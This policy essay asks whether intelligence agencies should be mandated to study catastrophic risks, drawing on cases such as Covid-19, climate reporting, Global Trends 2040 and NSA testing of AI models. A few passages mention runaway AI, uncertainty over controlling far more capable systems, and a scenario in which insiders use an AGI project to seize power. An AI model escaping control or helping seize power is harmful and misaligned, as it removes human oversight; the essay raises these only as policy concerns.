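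After a year, a review should check how well the reports in the Library of National Intelligence answer the four questions, not just count those with the right code. Suppose there are forty, of which thirty-five repeat the same two journal articles, three deal with army funding, and two come from a hospital contact who has since moved away. The army question then has a fair answer, but the question about mammals has none. The expert should tell the DNI this, propose a new way to answer the mammal question, and say whether the rank still makes sense.

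The review must also account for good news. If the institute ended the project in March and a reliable source confirmed it, the number of reports would fall and the subject would look neglected, even though the agencies had done exactly what the priority required. Reviewers need to record the questions analysts have closed as well as the reports they have issued. Otherwise, topic experts have a reason to keep producing reports on a subject that needs fewer of them.

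### Counting expected deaths

The expert in the example won the argument partly by describing a frightening laboratory. Ranking risks by arithmetic might seem fairer. In a hypothetical case, the same team of analysts could spend a year working on either of two risks.

Risk A is a type of terrorist attack with a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people in any year, so the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. Good intelligence would cut the chance by a tenth, from 50% to 45%. Risk B is an engineered pandemic with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing a billion people, so the expected toll is one million deaths a year. Good intelligence would cut this chance by only a ten-thousandth, from 0.1% to 0.09999%.

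| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Cut in the chance from intelligence | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 50% | 1,000 | 10% | 50 |
| Risk B | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.01% | 100 |

On these figures B should rank above A, even though the team would be a thousand times better at preventing A. But the ranking depends on the 0.01% figure, which nobody could have measured. If the true figure is 0.001%, the work on B avoids 10 expected deaths, a fifth as many as the work on A. If it is 0.1%, the work on B avoids 1,000, twenty times as many as the work on A. An honest expert could believe any of these three figures. An official who finds such small numbers silly will round 0.01% down to zero, and an enthusiast will round it up to 1%, which makes the work on B two hundred times as valuable as the work on A.

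The estimate for A is also less solid than it looks, because distinguishing a 45% yearly chance from a 50% one just by counting attacks would take centuries of records. But counterterrorism officers can point to plots they stopped and people they arrested, which gives some idea of whether 10% is plausible. The pathogen team might have one closed project to show for a decade's work, and could not prove that the project would ever have caused a pandemic.

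The calculation doesn't settle the ranking, but it narrows the argument. The two risks rank equally when intelligence cuts B by 0.005%, or one part in 20,000. Officials can then debate whether a particular team, working on particular laboratories, would prevent at least one in every 20,000 such pandemics. A team that reads foreign journals and sends its summaries to no particular official may well fall short. A team with a source inside the most dangerous institute, and a health secretary ready to act on its warnings, looks able to pass the threshold easily. The threshold would be much harder to meet for an asteroid, since astronomers would find it without the CIA's help.

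The comparison also assumes that both subjects start from nothing. A might already have 300 analysts, and the next five might cut the risk by only another 0.5%, avoiding two or three expected deaths. B might have none, so the next five would be the first to read the laboratory's purchase records. B could then deserve the five analysts even if their effect were much smaller than 0.005%, while A kept its 300 and its higher rank. The DNI has to decide both how important a subject is and where the next analyst should go, and a single rank can't show both when the answers differ.

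## The argument that agencies do not act without direction from leaders

A DNI can decide where to send the next pathogen analyst only after somebody has raised the subject. The case for a mandate rests largely on the claim that nobody will keep raising it unless leaders ask. The argument has three premises:

1. Agencies give staff and collection to the subjects that leaders ask about.
2. Leaders rarely ask about existential risk as such.
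3. Officials who pursue the subject unasked lack money, readers and career rewards.

If all three are true, an agency may produce an occasional paper on extinction, but sustained work needs direction from above.

Whether the argument holds depends on who counts as a leader. If any manager counts, it cannot be wrong, because every project has a manager who approved it. A more useful definition includes only people outside the agencies who can direct them, such as presidents, ministers, legislators and the DNI. Under that definition, MI5's new AI centre is evidence against the argument, unless ministers privately asked McCallum to open it.

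### Where the argument comes from

The first two premises both appear in *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’*, a January 2017 article in World Politics Review. It says most American intelligence agencies concentrate on near-term threats, "reflecting the time horizon of elected officials", who often care little about anything after the next election. The article also names exceptions, including the National Intelligence Council and a small Pentagon office, so it describes a strong tendency, which is easier to defend than a rule.

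The House Intelligence Committee explained the mechanism more fully in its review of how the agencies handled Covid-19. It said that more analysts writing about global health would "create more of a market for collection to feed their analysis", and that officials who found the results useful would ask for more.

Demand for intelligence on a subject and the supply of it can also both stay low, even if nobody involved is lazy or hostile. If few analysts work on the subject, collectors get few questions about it and produce few secret reports. Officials then conclude that intelligence has little to offer on the subject, so nobody funds more analysts.

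The committee also supported the third premise, saying that agencies treated pandemics as a "soft" threat. It wanted them to change their culture and staff incentives. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the committee, gave no promotion figures in his published statement on the review, so this is the judgement of people who interviewed officials rather than a measurement.

Demand does not have to start with leaders, though. Requirements usually come out of conversations between officials and analysts, and a president may ask about a subject only because of a good briefing. An energetic analyst could in principle create the demand that later gets the work funded.

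The words "as such" are important in the second premise, because nuclear attack has always ranked high and the argument hardly applies to it. The argument applies much better to questions that no department needs answered this year, such as whether an engineered pandemic is a greater danger than an AI system that escapes control. There is little public record on those questions. Climate change and pandemics have been intelligence subjects for much longer, so they are better tests of the argument.

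### Climate change

The CIA's MEDEA project, which Al Gore had supported, ended soon after he left office. The agency tried again in 2009, under its director, Leon Panetta, by opening a small Center on Climate Change and National Security. Republicans in Congress objected that the CIA had more urgent things to do. Panetta left in 2011, and the CIA closed the center the following year, saying that another office would continue the work.

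Barack Obama, who wanted action on climate change, was president the whole time, so a sympathetic president was not enough to keep the centre open. The change of director, the opposition in Congress or the tighter budgets of those years may have mattered more. The closure may also have changed little, since analysts can study droughts from another office.

President Biden was more specific. In an executive order signed a week after he took office in January 2021, he gave the DNI 120 days to prepare a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, which is a formal judgement agreed among the agencies. They had to write it whether or not their managers cared about the subject. ODNI published it in October, several months after the deadline.

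The annual threat assessment that Avril Haines presented to Congress that April was less emphatic about climate change than the president's order. It began with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and treated climate change later, among the transnational issues, mainly as something that would worsen instability, migration and competition between states. Haines spoke more strongly the following week at Biden's climate summit, where she said that climate change had to be at the centre of national security. The order had quickly produced a new document, but the agencies' main public report still put rival states ahead of climate change.

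The 2025 threat assessment no longer listed climate change as a threat in its own right. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked Tulsi Gabbard, the new Director of National Intelligence, who had decided to leave it out when it had been in "every one of the 11 prior reports". Gabbard replied that she had focused the assessment on "the most extreme and critical direct threats", according to Asia Times (2025). The assessment still discussed melting sea ice in the Arctic, where Russia and China were cooperating more closely, so it did cover climate change as a factor in a familiar rivalry.

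The 11 earlier reports that King counted include those from Trump's first term. Trump was no keener on the subject then, but analysts kept writing about it and his directors kept publishing their work. The subject disappeared only when a DNI decided to remove it. Agencies can evidently keep a subject in a report for years without much encouragement from the president.

The sequence supports the first premise only weakly, because leaders, budgets and public concern often changed together. Biden ordered the estimate after an election in which many of his voters cared about climate change, and the same voters might have led the agencies to act without an order. But Gabbard's own decision is by far the most likely cause of the omission in 2025, because she had been in office for about a month and public concern had not collapsed over the winter.

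Published reports also reveal very little about collection. An agency could drop climate change from its public testimony while keeping the same analysts on it, or emphasise it at a summit while assigning nobody to it. Congress could determine whether the work itself changed by comparing staffing and collection requests from before and after 2021 and 2025. Climate change is also an imperfect stand-in for existential risk. Thousands of scientists study it openly, so neglect by the CIA leaves a much smaller gap than neglect of a secret pathogen programme would.

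### Covid-19

Pandemics allow a more precise test because the committee's review includes dates. Schiff ordered the review in April 2020, and it became public on 15 December 2022 (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2022). Republican members and staff took part in the interviews and document reviews, but the report was the Democrats' own. Schiff had also led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, which is a reason to trust the report's dates more than its judgment of Trump.

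The committee found that the agencies' attention to health security and their spending on it had been inconsistent before 2020, even though several DNIs had warned about diseases that cross borders. Those directors were leaders, but they were describing a danger to others, and such testimony does not necessarily give anyone in the agencies a new task. The argument therefore works only if "direction" means assigning work, because the directors' warnings evidently did not produce much of it.

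The first activity the committee could find was on 31 December 2019, when an analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence entered a notice from ProMED, a public service that reports outbreaks, into a tracking tool and considered whether to update a pandemic warning. On 24 January the centre judged that the virus had "a roughly even chance" of becoming a global pandemic within four months. The centre did not need a president's request to do this work, because watching for foreign diseases was already its job.

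The other agencies did not issue a community-wide order to increase collection until 29 January, four weeks after the ProMED notice. Until then, their reports relied on published sources, diplomatic cables and the views of their own experts. CNN (2022) reported that the medical centre's analysts told the committee they had grown "frustrated at the lack of clandestine collection to inform their analysis". One intelligence briefer faced "frustration and anger" from officials who wanted answers the agencies were not organised to provide.

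The committee found "little indication" that the agencies' most advanced collection was producing anything valuable to policymakers in those weeks (Fortune, 2023). This is hard to reconcile with Loch Johnson's account that informants' reports from hospital emergency rooms helped the medical centre raise the alarm. The committee had reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020, so its version is probably more reliable.

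The contrast between the medical centre and the rest of the community is good evidence for the first premise. Analysts with a standing duty noticed the outbreak on the day the notice appeared, while agencies that had treated the subject as secondary needed a month to redirect their collectors. But the centre was deep inside the Defense Department, and Schiff thought it lacked the profile to get the attention of other agencies, the National Security Council or Congress. Its duty led it to produce a warning, but that wasn't enough to make the CIA start recruiting sources.

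The order of 29 January fits the argument less well. Schiff says the intelligence community issued it, but does not say the White House asked for it. Some White House officials were alarmed, and Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, was trying to convince the president that the outbreak would be "a really big thing". But Trump was playing down the danger in public, so the agencies apparently increased collection without much encouragement from him.

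The agencies also kept warning Trump. On 30 January the CIA began issuing the kind of short update it reserves for potential crises. In early February one agency coordinated an item for the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary for the president. The item concluded that containment was unlikely. Later that month the virus probably appeared in the Brief on four consecutive days. The committee had to infer some of this because the administration refused to hand over the Brief. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, seven weeks after the medical centre had put the chance of a pandemic at about even.

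He later said that the agencies had described the virus in "a very non-threatening" way, but the committee rejected this as inconsistent with what analysts published in late January and February. If the committee was right, the agencies failed early because they were unprepared, and the president later failed to use what they told him. A mandate might have fixed the first failure but would have had little effect on the second, which fits Davis's account of inconvenient warnings.

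### What happened after the pandemic

Schiff expected attention to fade. He borrowed the phrase "crisis and complacency" from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which had used it to describe a cycle in which each outbreak leads to calls for investment, but the investment does not follow.

Congress tried to break the cycle by putting duties into law. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, the intelligence bill it considered in 2020 required a National Intelligence Estimate on global pandemics and made a yearly report on emerging diseases permanent. Congress went further in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, explicitly adding foreign biological threats to the mission of ODNI's counterproliferation centre, which became the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. Haines also raised the priority of global health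 security. The committee regarded the renamed centre as an interim measure and still wanted a separate one devoted to health.

In August 2025, by contrast, an ODNI fact sheet announced that Gabbard was cutting back the centre and moving its core functions elsewhere in the office. It called the centre redundant because the National Intelligence Council already followed the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and said that acting on global health issues "falls well outside of ODNI's core mission". Congress had written biological threats into the centre's mission less than four years earlier.

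The saving of about $29 million a year was small compared with a national intelligence budget of more than $80 billion, so Gabbard's view of the mission probably mattered more than the money. Her redundancy argument has some merit, because two offices following the same weapons programmes may well duplicate work. But it does not apply to natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents, which are not weapons proliferation.

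The centre's fate supports the view that leaders control how much attention a subject gets. It also weakens the case for mandates that only add a subject to a mission. Congress had added the subject by statute, but a DNI who disagreed could still shrink the office responsible. As far as the public record indicates, the statute did not set a number of analysts or require a yearly product whose absence would be noticed.

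### *Global Trends* and the paragraph nobody asked for

The best public evidence against the argument is a single paragraph in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, published in April 2021. The paragraph, headed "Existential Risks", names "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". It says such events are difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but that identifying them and planning in advance can provide some resilience. It defines existential threats as ones that "could damage life on a global scale", which is much broader than extinction.

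Nobody outside the council seems to have requested the paragraph. In the foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the Strategic Futures Group, which produces the series, says that it develops its own method for each edition and that choosing which issues to include is one of its main difficulties. The group consulted academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society organisations in Africa and high school students in Washington, but it mentions no president, DNI or member of Congress who commissioned the edition. The council timed each edition for the start of a presidential term, so the series had a regular audience and successive directors had at least tolerated it, but the group chose the content.

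So analysts can take up existential risk, and even publish on it, without direction. The edition ran to 156 pages (Sewell, 2021, *ODNI Releases Global Trends Report, Forecasting Challenges Over Next Two Decades*), but existential risk got only one paragraph, at the end of the technology chapter. Elsewhere in the chapter, a table on biotechnology lists weapons and accidental misuse among the risks of synthetic organisms, and a chart on AI describes the emergence and capability of human-level systems only as "unclear". *Global Trends* also states that it is not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies, so no agency had to accept the paragraph or act on it.

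*Global Trends* required no secret collection either. Treverton, who chaired the council during Obama's second term, says that hardly any secret information is much help when looking more than about a year ahead. For the 2017 edition, his team instead contacted more than two thousand people. This kind of work is comparatively cheap, and a few interested analysts can do it with a travel budget and permission to talk to outsiders. Those resources would not have let them redirect a satellite or recruit a source in a weapons laboratory. *Global Trends* is therefore strong evidence that agencies do analysis without direction from leaders, but only weak evidence that they collect intelligence without it.

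Analysis that nobody requested can also go unread. The 2017 edition, prepared for the incoming Trump administration, covered the risk of a global pandemic and the economic disruption it could cause, as ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* points out. Three years later, the agencies were still poorly prepared to collect intelligence on one. An opinion article in The Japan Times (2021) argued that insight is wasted when policymakers are not paying attention. Carson and Rogers did quote the existential risk paragraph when they argued for the 2022 Act, but that law gave the DNI no role, so the paragraph helped to create work for other departments.

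The series ended before a 2025 edition appeared. Gabbard's staff reviewed a draft and, according to ODNI's fact sheet, found that it broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group. Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

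Gabbard did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot judge whether the analysis was poor. Either way, the fact sheet treats conflict with the president's priorities as a fault in a study that was supposed to look 20 years ahead. Most of the dangers in the 2021 paragraph would probably not have offended anyone in the White House, but they were dropped because they were in the same document as climate change.

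The cut was also part of a much larger staff reduction. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that ODNI would shrink from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300, so some long-range work might have ended even under a DNI who supported it. But Gabbard also told the agencies' advanced research organisation, IARPA, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts "that may or may not be relevant". The two decisions suggest that she was deliberately shifting attention away from long-term risks.

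### The reported bid to evaluate AI models

A second possible counterexample comes from 2026, when intelligence agencies appeared to be competing for work on a new danger. The Washington Post reported in May that the Trump administration was sharply split over a plan to give the agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. One person called the dispute between Commerce Department officials and national security aides a "knife fight". Commerce already had a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had established relationships with AI companies.

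The reporting mostly suggests that the White House started this fight. If the agencies had started it, that would be good evidence that they seek out new risks without direction. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) describes the plan as a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Lawfare says the national cyber director, who works for the president, pitched a centre within ODNI. Agency heads may have encouraged him in private. But on the public evidence, the president's staff were offering the agencies work, which is what we would expect if agencies do not act without direction from leaders.

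The NSA's behaviour is better evidence of initiative. People familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency was already testing Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had held back from full public release because of its hacking ability. This was before Trump signed his order on testing in June. A classified instruction may have come first, but the NSA hardly needed one, since its main job is breaking into and defending computers. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency access to the most capable hacking tools.

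The June order did not create the proposed centre, but it gave the security agencies much of what had been in dispute. The NSA shares the job of developing the classified tests with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). But the NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other offices. By August the agency sounded enthusiastic. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model.

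Kosiba was talking about AI as a tool as much as a danger. Officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA can do this work without asking whether a model might escape human control, although the tests could produce relevant evidence. An agency that volunteers for AI work because AI helps it hack may show no interest in questions about AI that are unrelated to hacking.

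Direction from leaders also reduced some of the government's existing work. About a week after the order, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued testing internally, but outside researchers lost a public source of evidence about dangerous models because leaders had taken a stronger interest in the subject. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it was allocated $10 million a year and that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

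### How much direction is necessary, and in what form

Analysts can notice a danger and write about it without direction from leaders. No president asked for the medical centre's warning or the *Global Trends* paragraph, and climate change stayed in the threat assessment through Trump's first term. An agency also needs little prompting when a new danger resembles its existing work, as hacking by AI does for the NSA.

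Direction from leaders is probably necessary for sustained work on dangers that fall outside agencies' usual missions. Someone with authority over all the agencies involved has to start any joint collection, and in January 2020 that took a month. Analysts can begin long-range work without permission, but they can continue only while leaders tolerate it. The evidence for this is a handful of American cases in which other things were also changing. A classified team that had studied extinction for twenty years on its own initiative would disprove the claim, and the public would not know about it.

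Agency heads, the DNI and congressional committees can also start or stop projects, sometimes against the president's priorities. The agencies stepped up collection on Covid-19 while Trump was minimising it, and the CIA closed its climate centre under a president who cared about the climate. Advocates may therefore fail if they persuade only the president, and a determined agency head's support may be enough to make progress for a few years.

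Direction from leaders is not enough. Biden's order produced an estimate on climate change, but four years later the subject had no section in the main threat report. Congress gave ODNI's centre a biological mission, and Gabbard cut the centre back anyway. Even good intelligence does not guarantee that a president will act on it. A mandate can address only some of these failures. It can assign analysts and collectors and require them to report, but it can't make leaders interested in what they find.

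Direction has to be written down if the work needs to outlast the president who ordered it. While in office, a president can influence the agencies a great deal by making his wishes known. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, argued that a DNI would fail without the president's "explicit mandate", by which he meant that the president should say plainly how he saw the job. John Ratcliffe, DNI in Trump's first term, credited his progress in getting other agencies to follow him solely to Trump's repeated statements of support. Both views appear in Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for a new administration, and Ratcliffe was praising the president who had appointed him. Still, agency heads plausibly listen to a president who keeps repeating himself, though they no longer have to once he leaves office.

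Two ODNI publications suggest that a written duty can help keep a report from being cancelled, though it may not protect everything in it. The U.S. Code requires the DNI to send Congress an assessment of worldwide threats every year, while *Global Trends* seems to have rested on custom. In 2025 the DNI objected to material in the fields of both reports. She cancelled *Global Trends*, but the threat assessment still came out, without its section on climate change.

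The comparison is imperfect, since a DNI gets more use out of a yearly threat assessment than out of a study of the 2040s. But it suggests that a law requiring a report can preserve the report better than any subject in it, unless the law specifies what the report must cover. The yearly report also came with a hearing, where King asked Gabbard why climate change was missing and she had to answer in public. The existential risk paragraph had no due date, so no committee was expecting another.

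## Whether intelligence agencies are the right bodies for these risks

The case for a mandate assumes that intelligence agencies can tell leaders things about these risks that scientists, health bodies and emergency planners cannot. Otherwise, a law protecting their reports from cancellation is not worth having. The assumption is plausible for a hidden weapons laboratory but doubtful for a volcano.

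### Secrets and uncertainties

A secret is a fact that somebody knows and keeps from others. Intelligence collection can uncover it, at least in principle, because there is a person to recruit, a message to intercept or a building to photograph. An uncertainty is something nobody knows yet, so no informant can reveal it. Research can settle some uncertainties, such as whether a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth, but others will remain unresolved until the event.

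Most questions about catastrophe involve both secrets and uncertainties. If a military institute alters an animal virus, whether the virus already spreads between mammals is a secret that a stolen laboratory notebook might reveal. How many people the virus would kill if it escaped is uncertain even to the scientist who made it, and the notebook would only help an epidemiologist make a better guess.

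| Risk | A secret that collection might uncover | An uncertainty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Whether a country has moved warheads out of storage | Whether its leader would use them in a crisis |
| Engineered pathogens | Whether a military laboratory is altering a virus | How far the virus would spread outside |
| Advanced AI | How capable a foreign company's unreleased model is | Whether people could control a far more capable one |
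| Extreme climate change | What limits on emissions a government would privately accept | When a rainforest would pass the point of recovery |
| Asteroids | Whether a government is withholding tracking data | Where the undiscovered ones are |
| Supervolcanoes | Whether a government is hiding signs of unrest | When the next supereruption will come |

Leaders' intentions are hard to classify because a president may be hiding a plan, or may have no plan and decide in ten minutes. Intelligence agencies have long experience writing careful estimates in either case. But when nobody is hiding anything, their analysts work from the same material as everyone else, and a scientist who has studied the subject for thirty years will usually know it better.

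### From nuclear war to volcanoes

Of these risks, nuclear war involves the most secrets. Governments hide where their weapons are, how quickly they could fire them, who can give the order and what would make them fear an attack. Outsiders can study parts of the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says the organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty has a network of more than 330 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions. Academic researchers also model the famine that might follow a war. But the network gives no warning before the first explosion, and the famine models need no secret data. Intelligence agencies are much better placed than outsiders to find out that a rival has mistaken an exercise for preparations to attack.

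Intelligence agencies already collect information on nuclear weapons, so a mandate would add little to that work. It could lead them to ask which misunderstandings are most likely to end in a full-scale nuclear exchange, including those their own government might cause. Military officials have less reason to ask this.

With engineered pathogens, the hidden facts are who is doing the work, why, and what accidents have happened. The World Health Organization and national health bodies watch for outbreaks. The United States also created a White House pandemic office, whose tasks included detecting biological threats (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*). All of these bodies depend heavily on what governments choose to report. Rovner (2021), in *Think Small*, points out that governments may conceal how an outbreak began if they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation,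 and are unlikely to reveal how a disease has weakened their armed forces.

Intelligence agencies can look for those facts, although American agencies were slow to do so when Covid-19 appeared. A mandate would probably add more here than on any other natural or biological danger, because public science leaves much unknown and a few good sources could supply some of the missing information. The mandate would help less against a small group using ordinary equipment, which might leave very little evidence to collect.

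The science of extreme climate change is public, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses it, so the relevant secrets are mainly political. A government entering climate negotiations would like to know what the other side will refuse, and an intelligence agency may be able to find out. This could lead to a better agreement, but it would not improve estimates of how hot the planet will get.

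Intelligence agencies can add very little on asteroids and supervolcanoes, because scientists already monitor both openly. American and Philippine volcanologists forecast the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in time for tens of thousands of people to leave, including the staff of a nearby American air base. An agency might help if a government kept foreign scientists away from a restless volcano, or if rivals suspected that a mission to deflect an asteroid was really a weapons test. Neither possibility justifies a permanent team, since one analyst could watch for both by reading the scientists' reports for a few days a year.

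### AI laboratories at home and abroad

Foreign AI projects have the kinds of secrets that intelligence agencies are used to collecting, such as how capable their unreleased models are, how many smuggled chips they use and whether they have had accidents. American companies have similar secrets, but the government can ask for many of them openly. Nobody in any country knows whether people could keep control of an AI system much more capable than themselves, so no agency could learn the answer by spying.

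Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal assigns these questions to different bodies. She considers what the United States should do if it took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking, but does not argue that it should take over. A separate intelligence and scenario-planning division, perhaps inside the Defense Department, would follow rivals' progress, chiefly China's. Its staff would estimate data centres' power consumption from electricity grid data, trace smuggled chips, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers.

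They would also write detailed plans for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse names five:

- The United States pauses its own project because the next model looks too dangerous.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens war because it fears that the project is about to succeed.
- China reaches AGI first.
- A foreign state steals a model.
- People inside the project use it to seize power.

She would separate this division from the teams building AGI because those teams might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Her precedent is the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. For example, it accepted a small risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

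Intelligence about rivals' AI progress can influence how much risk a government takes, which is a good reason for agencies to work on AI but also a reason for caution. A reliable report that China is two years behind could persuade a president to wait for better safety tests, while a mistaken report that it is two months behind could persuade him to skip them. Bad intelligence about an AI race could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, whereas bad intelligence about a volcano has no effect on whether it erupts.

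Separating the division from the builders would not remove every bias. The Defense Department has its own reasons to fear Chinese progress, and Clayton's two jobs give him a version of the conflict that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Open analysis is a partial check on these biases. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites later work suggesting that a simple extrapolation of existing trends could have predicted its performance, a calculation anyone could have made from the published figures.

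Hastings-Woodhouse would have auditors, a team that estimates risk, and a civilian-led board, rather than the division, judge whether American models are safe. Wasil and colleagues also prefer open methods at home. They want a government agency to interview employees of AI companies regularly, place inspectors inside the companies, and run a hotline staffed by people who understand the dangers. In one of their scenarios, employees of a leading company see the danger coming and could alert the government but do not know whom to contact, a problem that a well-publicised hotline would solve more cheaply than an informant.

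### Rovner's case for doing less

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, wrote *Think Small* in June 2021, five months after Biden ordered the intelligence estimate on climate change. He argues that agencies should do less on subjects such as climate change and disease, and confine themselves to questions on which public data is scarce. He does not want them to ignore these subjects, and he accepts that security means more than protection from armies.

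The first premise is that open research already supplies the great majority of what governments need to know. This is plainly true of climate change and largely true of natural disease. But Rovner chose the examples that best support his argument, and he does not discuss AI or engineered pathogens, where companies and armies withhold results that outside scientists would need. His premise is therefore a reason for agencies to choose their subjects carefully, but a much weaker reason to avoid catastrophic risk altogether.

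He also holds that secret information is what makes agencies valuable to leaders, who can already turn to think tanks, journalists and academics. An estimate based entirely on public sources gives a busy official no particular reason to read it. The best reply is that agencies are also trained to state how sure they are, and that they meet leaders regularly. A prime minister who will never open a journal article on soil may read two pages about food shortages from her intelligence chiefs. On this view, though, the agencies would sometimes be acting as messengers, which another office with the same access could do.

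Duplicating civilian research wastes time and may also draw intelligence agencies into politics. Rovner writes that in the 1990s the CIA produced environmental analyses that repeated the work of academics and the Environmental Protection Agency. He fears that politicians would use such reports mainly to support their positions in public arguments. The government can avoid most of the duplication by asking a civilian body to do the science and the agencies to fill in what it cannot find. The political danger is harder to address. Climate change has since been added to and dropped from American intelligence reports as administrations changed, much as one would expect from Rovner's argument.

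An explicit mandate could also overstretch agencies. Rovner thinks that their special skills of stealing and interpreting secrets will decay if they spend too much time collaborating with outsiders. This seems exaggerated, since the officer who recruits informants and the analyst who reads virology papers are different people. But budgets are finite, so an agency that takes on engineered pathogens will have to give up other work. Giving up that work is hardest to justify for broad studies that a university could write.

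Recruitment could suffer too. Rovner suspects that climate scientists and epidemiologists would have little reason to join an agency, or stay in one, if the work resembled their old jobs. He cites research on analysts who left partly because of "a perceived loss of access and prestige". Agencies can avoid this by borrowing scientists for particular problems, as the CIA did with MEDEA. They can also give an expert on dangerous viruses secret information about a foreign weapons programme, which no university could offer.

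His last premise concerns the outsiders' interests. The World Health Organization needs governments and patients to trust it, and alleged intelligence operations have angered it before. Academics guard their independence for similar reasons. This objection has no good reply if the agencies run the work themselves. If a civilian body runs it, scientists can deal with that body, and the agencies can read what it publishes without dealing directly with the scientists or the WHO.

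Rovner's own alternative is compatible with a narrow mandate. He imagines a China desk officer at the State Department who wants to know what Xi Jinping privately thinks of American climate proposals, who advises him, and whether those advisers disagree. An officer working on AI could similarly ask whether anyone close to Xi fears losing control of advanced systems, and whether Xi would accept a limit on them if he could check that the United States was obeying it too. No published paper can answer these questions, and the answers could matter more than another general study of AI risk.

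### Strategic disaster intelligence

Advocates of strategic disaster intelligence agree with Rovner that agencies lack scientific expertise, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think agencies should work more closely with scientists and with people who have local knowledge, so that governments get earlier warning of catastrophic events. One advocate, the political scientist and former senior US Energy Department intelligence adviser Chad Briggs, writes in *Lessons for hybrid disaster risk intelligence* that traditional assessments have struggled to keep pace with the range of new security risks.

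On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three reactors melted down. Geologists had already published evidence that a tsunami in 869 had carried sand far inland on the same stretch of coast. The accident also affected other countries. American warships that came to help sailed into radioactive fallout, and Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations.

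The US Geological Survey has modelled a hypothetical large earthquake off Alaska whose tsunami damages the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle much of America's trade with Asia. As seas rise, a smaller earthquake could flood the same docks. In this case the warning has come before the disaster, so there is still time to trace what would fail next, from fuel supplies in Hawaii to naval deployments, and to prepare.

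The Japanese case shows a convincing failure, but it is less convincing that an intelligence agency is the remedy. Learning about the tsunami of 869 did not require espionage. Nobody used the sand deposits that geologists had found to judge how high a sea wall should be, then worked out what an inadequate wall would mean for electricity supplies and foreign navies. An intelligence agency could do that, but so could a well-run emergency planning office with a few good scientists. Agencies have a clearer advantage in the later steps, such as assessing how a rival would behave if a tsunami disabled an American naval base.

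Rovner and the advocates of disaster intelligence agree that scientists know more about hazards than agencies do. Rovner would leave scientists to report their own findings, while the advocates doubt that the findings will reach the officials who need them. Fukushima is some evidence for the advocates' view, because experts had published the warning and the people responsible did not act on it.

### The British assessment of ecosystem collapse

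Britain has since tried something close to disaster intelligence. The UK Government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) applies intelligence methods to the loss of forests, reefs and other natural systems. The government published the 14-page text on 20 January, after a freedom of information request by the environmental think tank Green Alliance.

It is hard to establish who wrote the text, which names no authors. The environment minister Mary Creagh told an MP in a written answer that it was "not produced by any single department" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Protection*, 2026). The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'* reports that the environment department led the work and sought expertise from the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who approve British intelligence assessments. Carroll (2026), in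 *Ecosystem Collapse Threatens UK National Security, Spy Chiefs Warn*, cites a Guardian report that the Joint Intelligence Committee was responsible.

In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Richard Nugee, a lieutenant general who had written a climate report for the Ministry of Defence, credited the intelligence agencies with the assessment but said he did not know who had commissioned it. These accounts are consistent if the environment department organised the assessment and the Joint Intelligence Committee approved it, but that is an inference. The assessment is therefore not proof that British intelligence agencies took up ecology on their own initiative.

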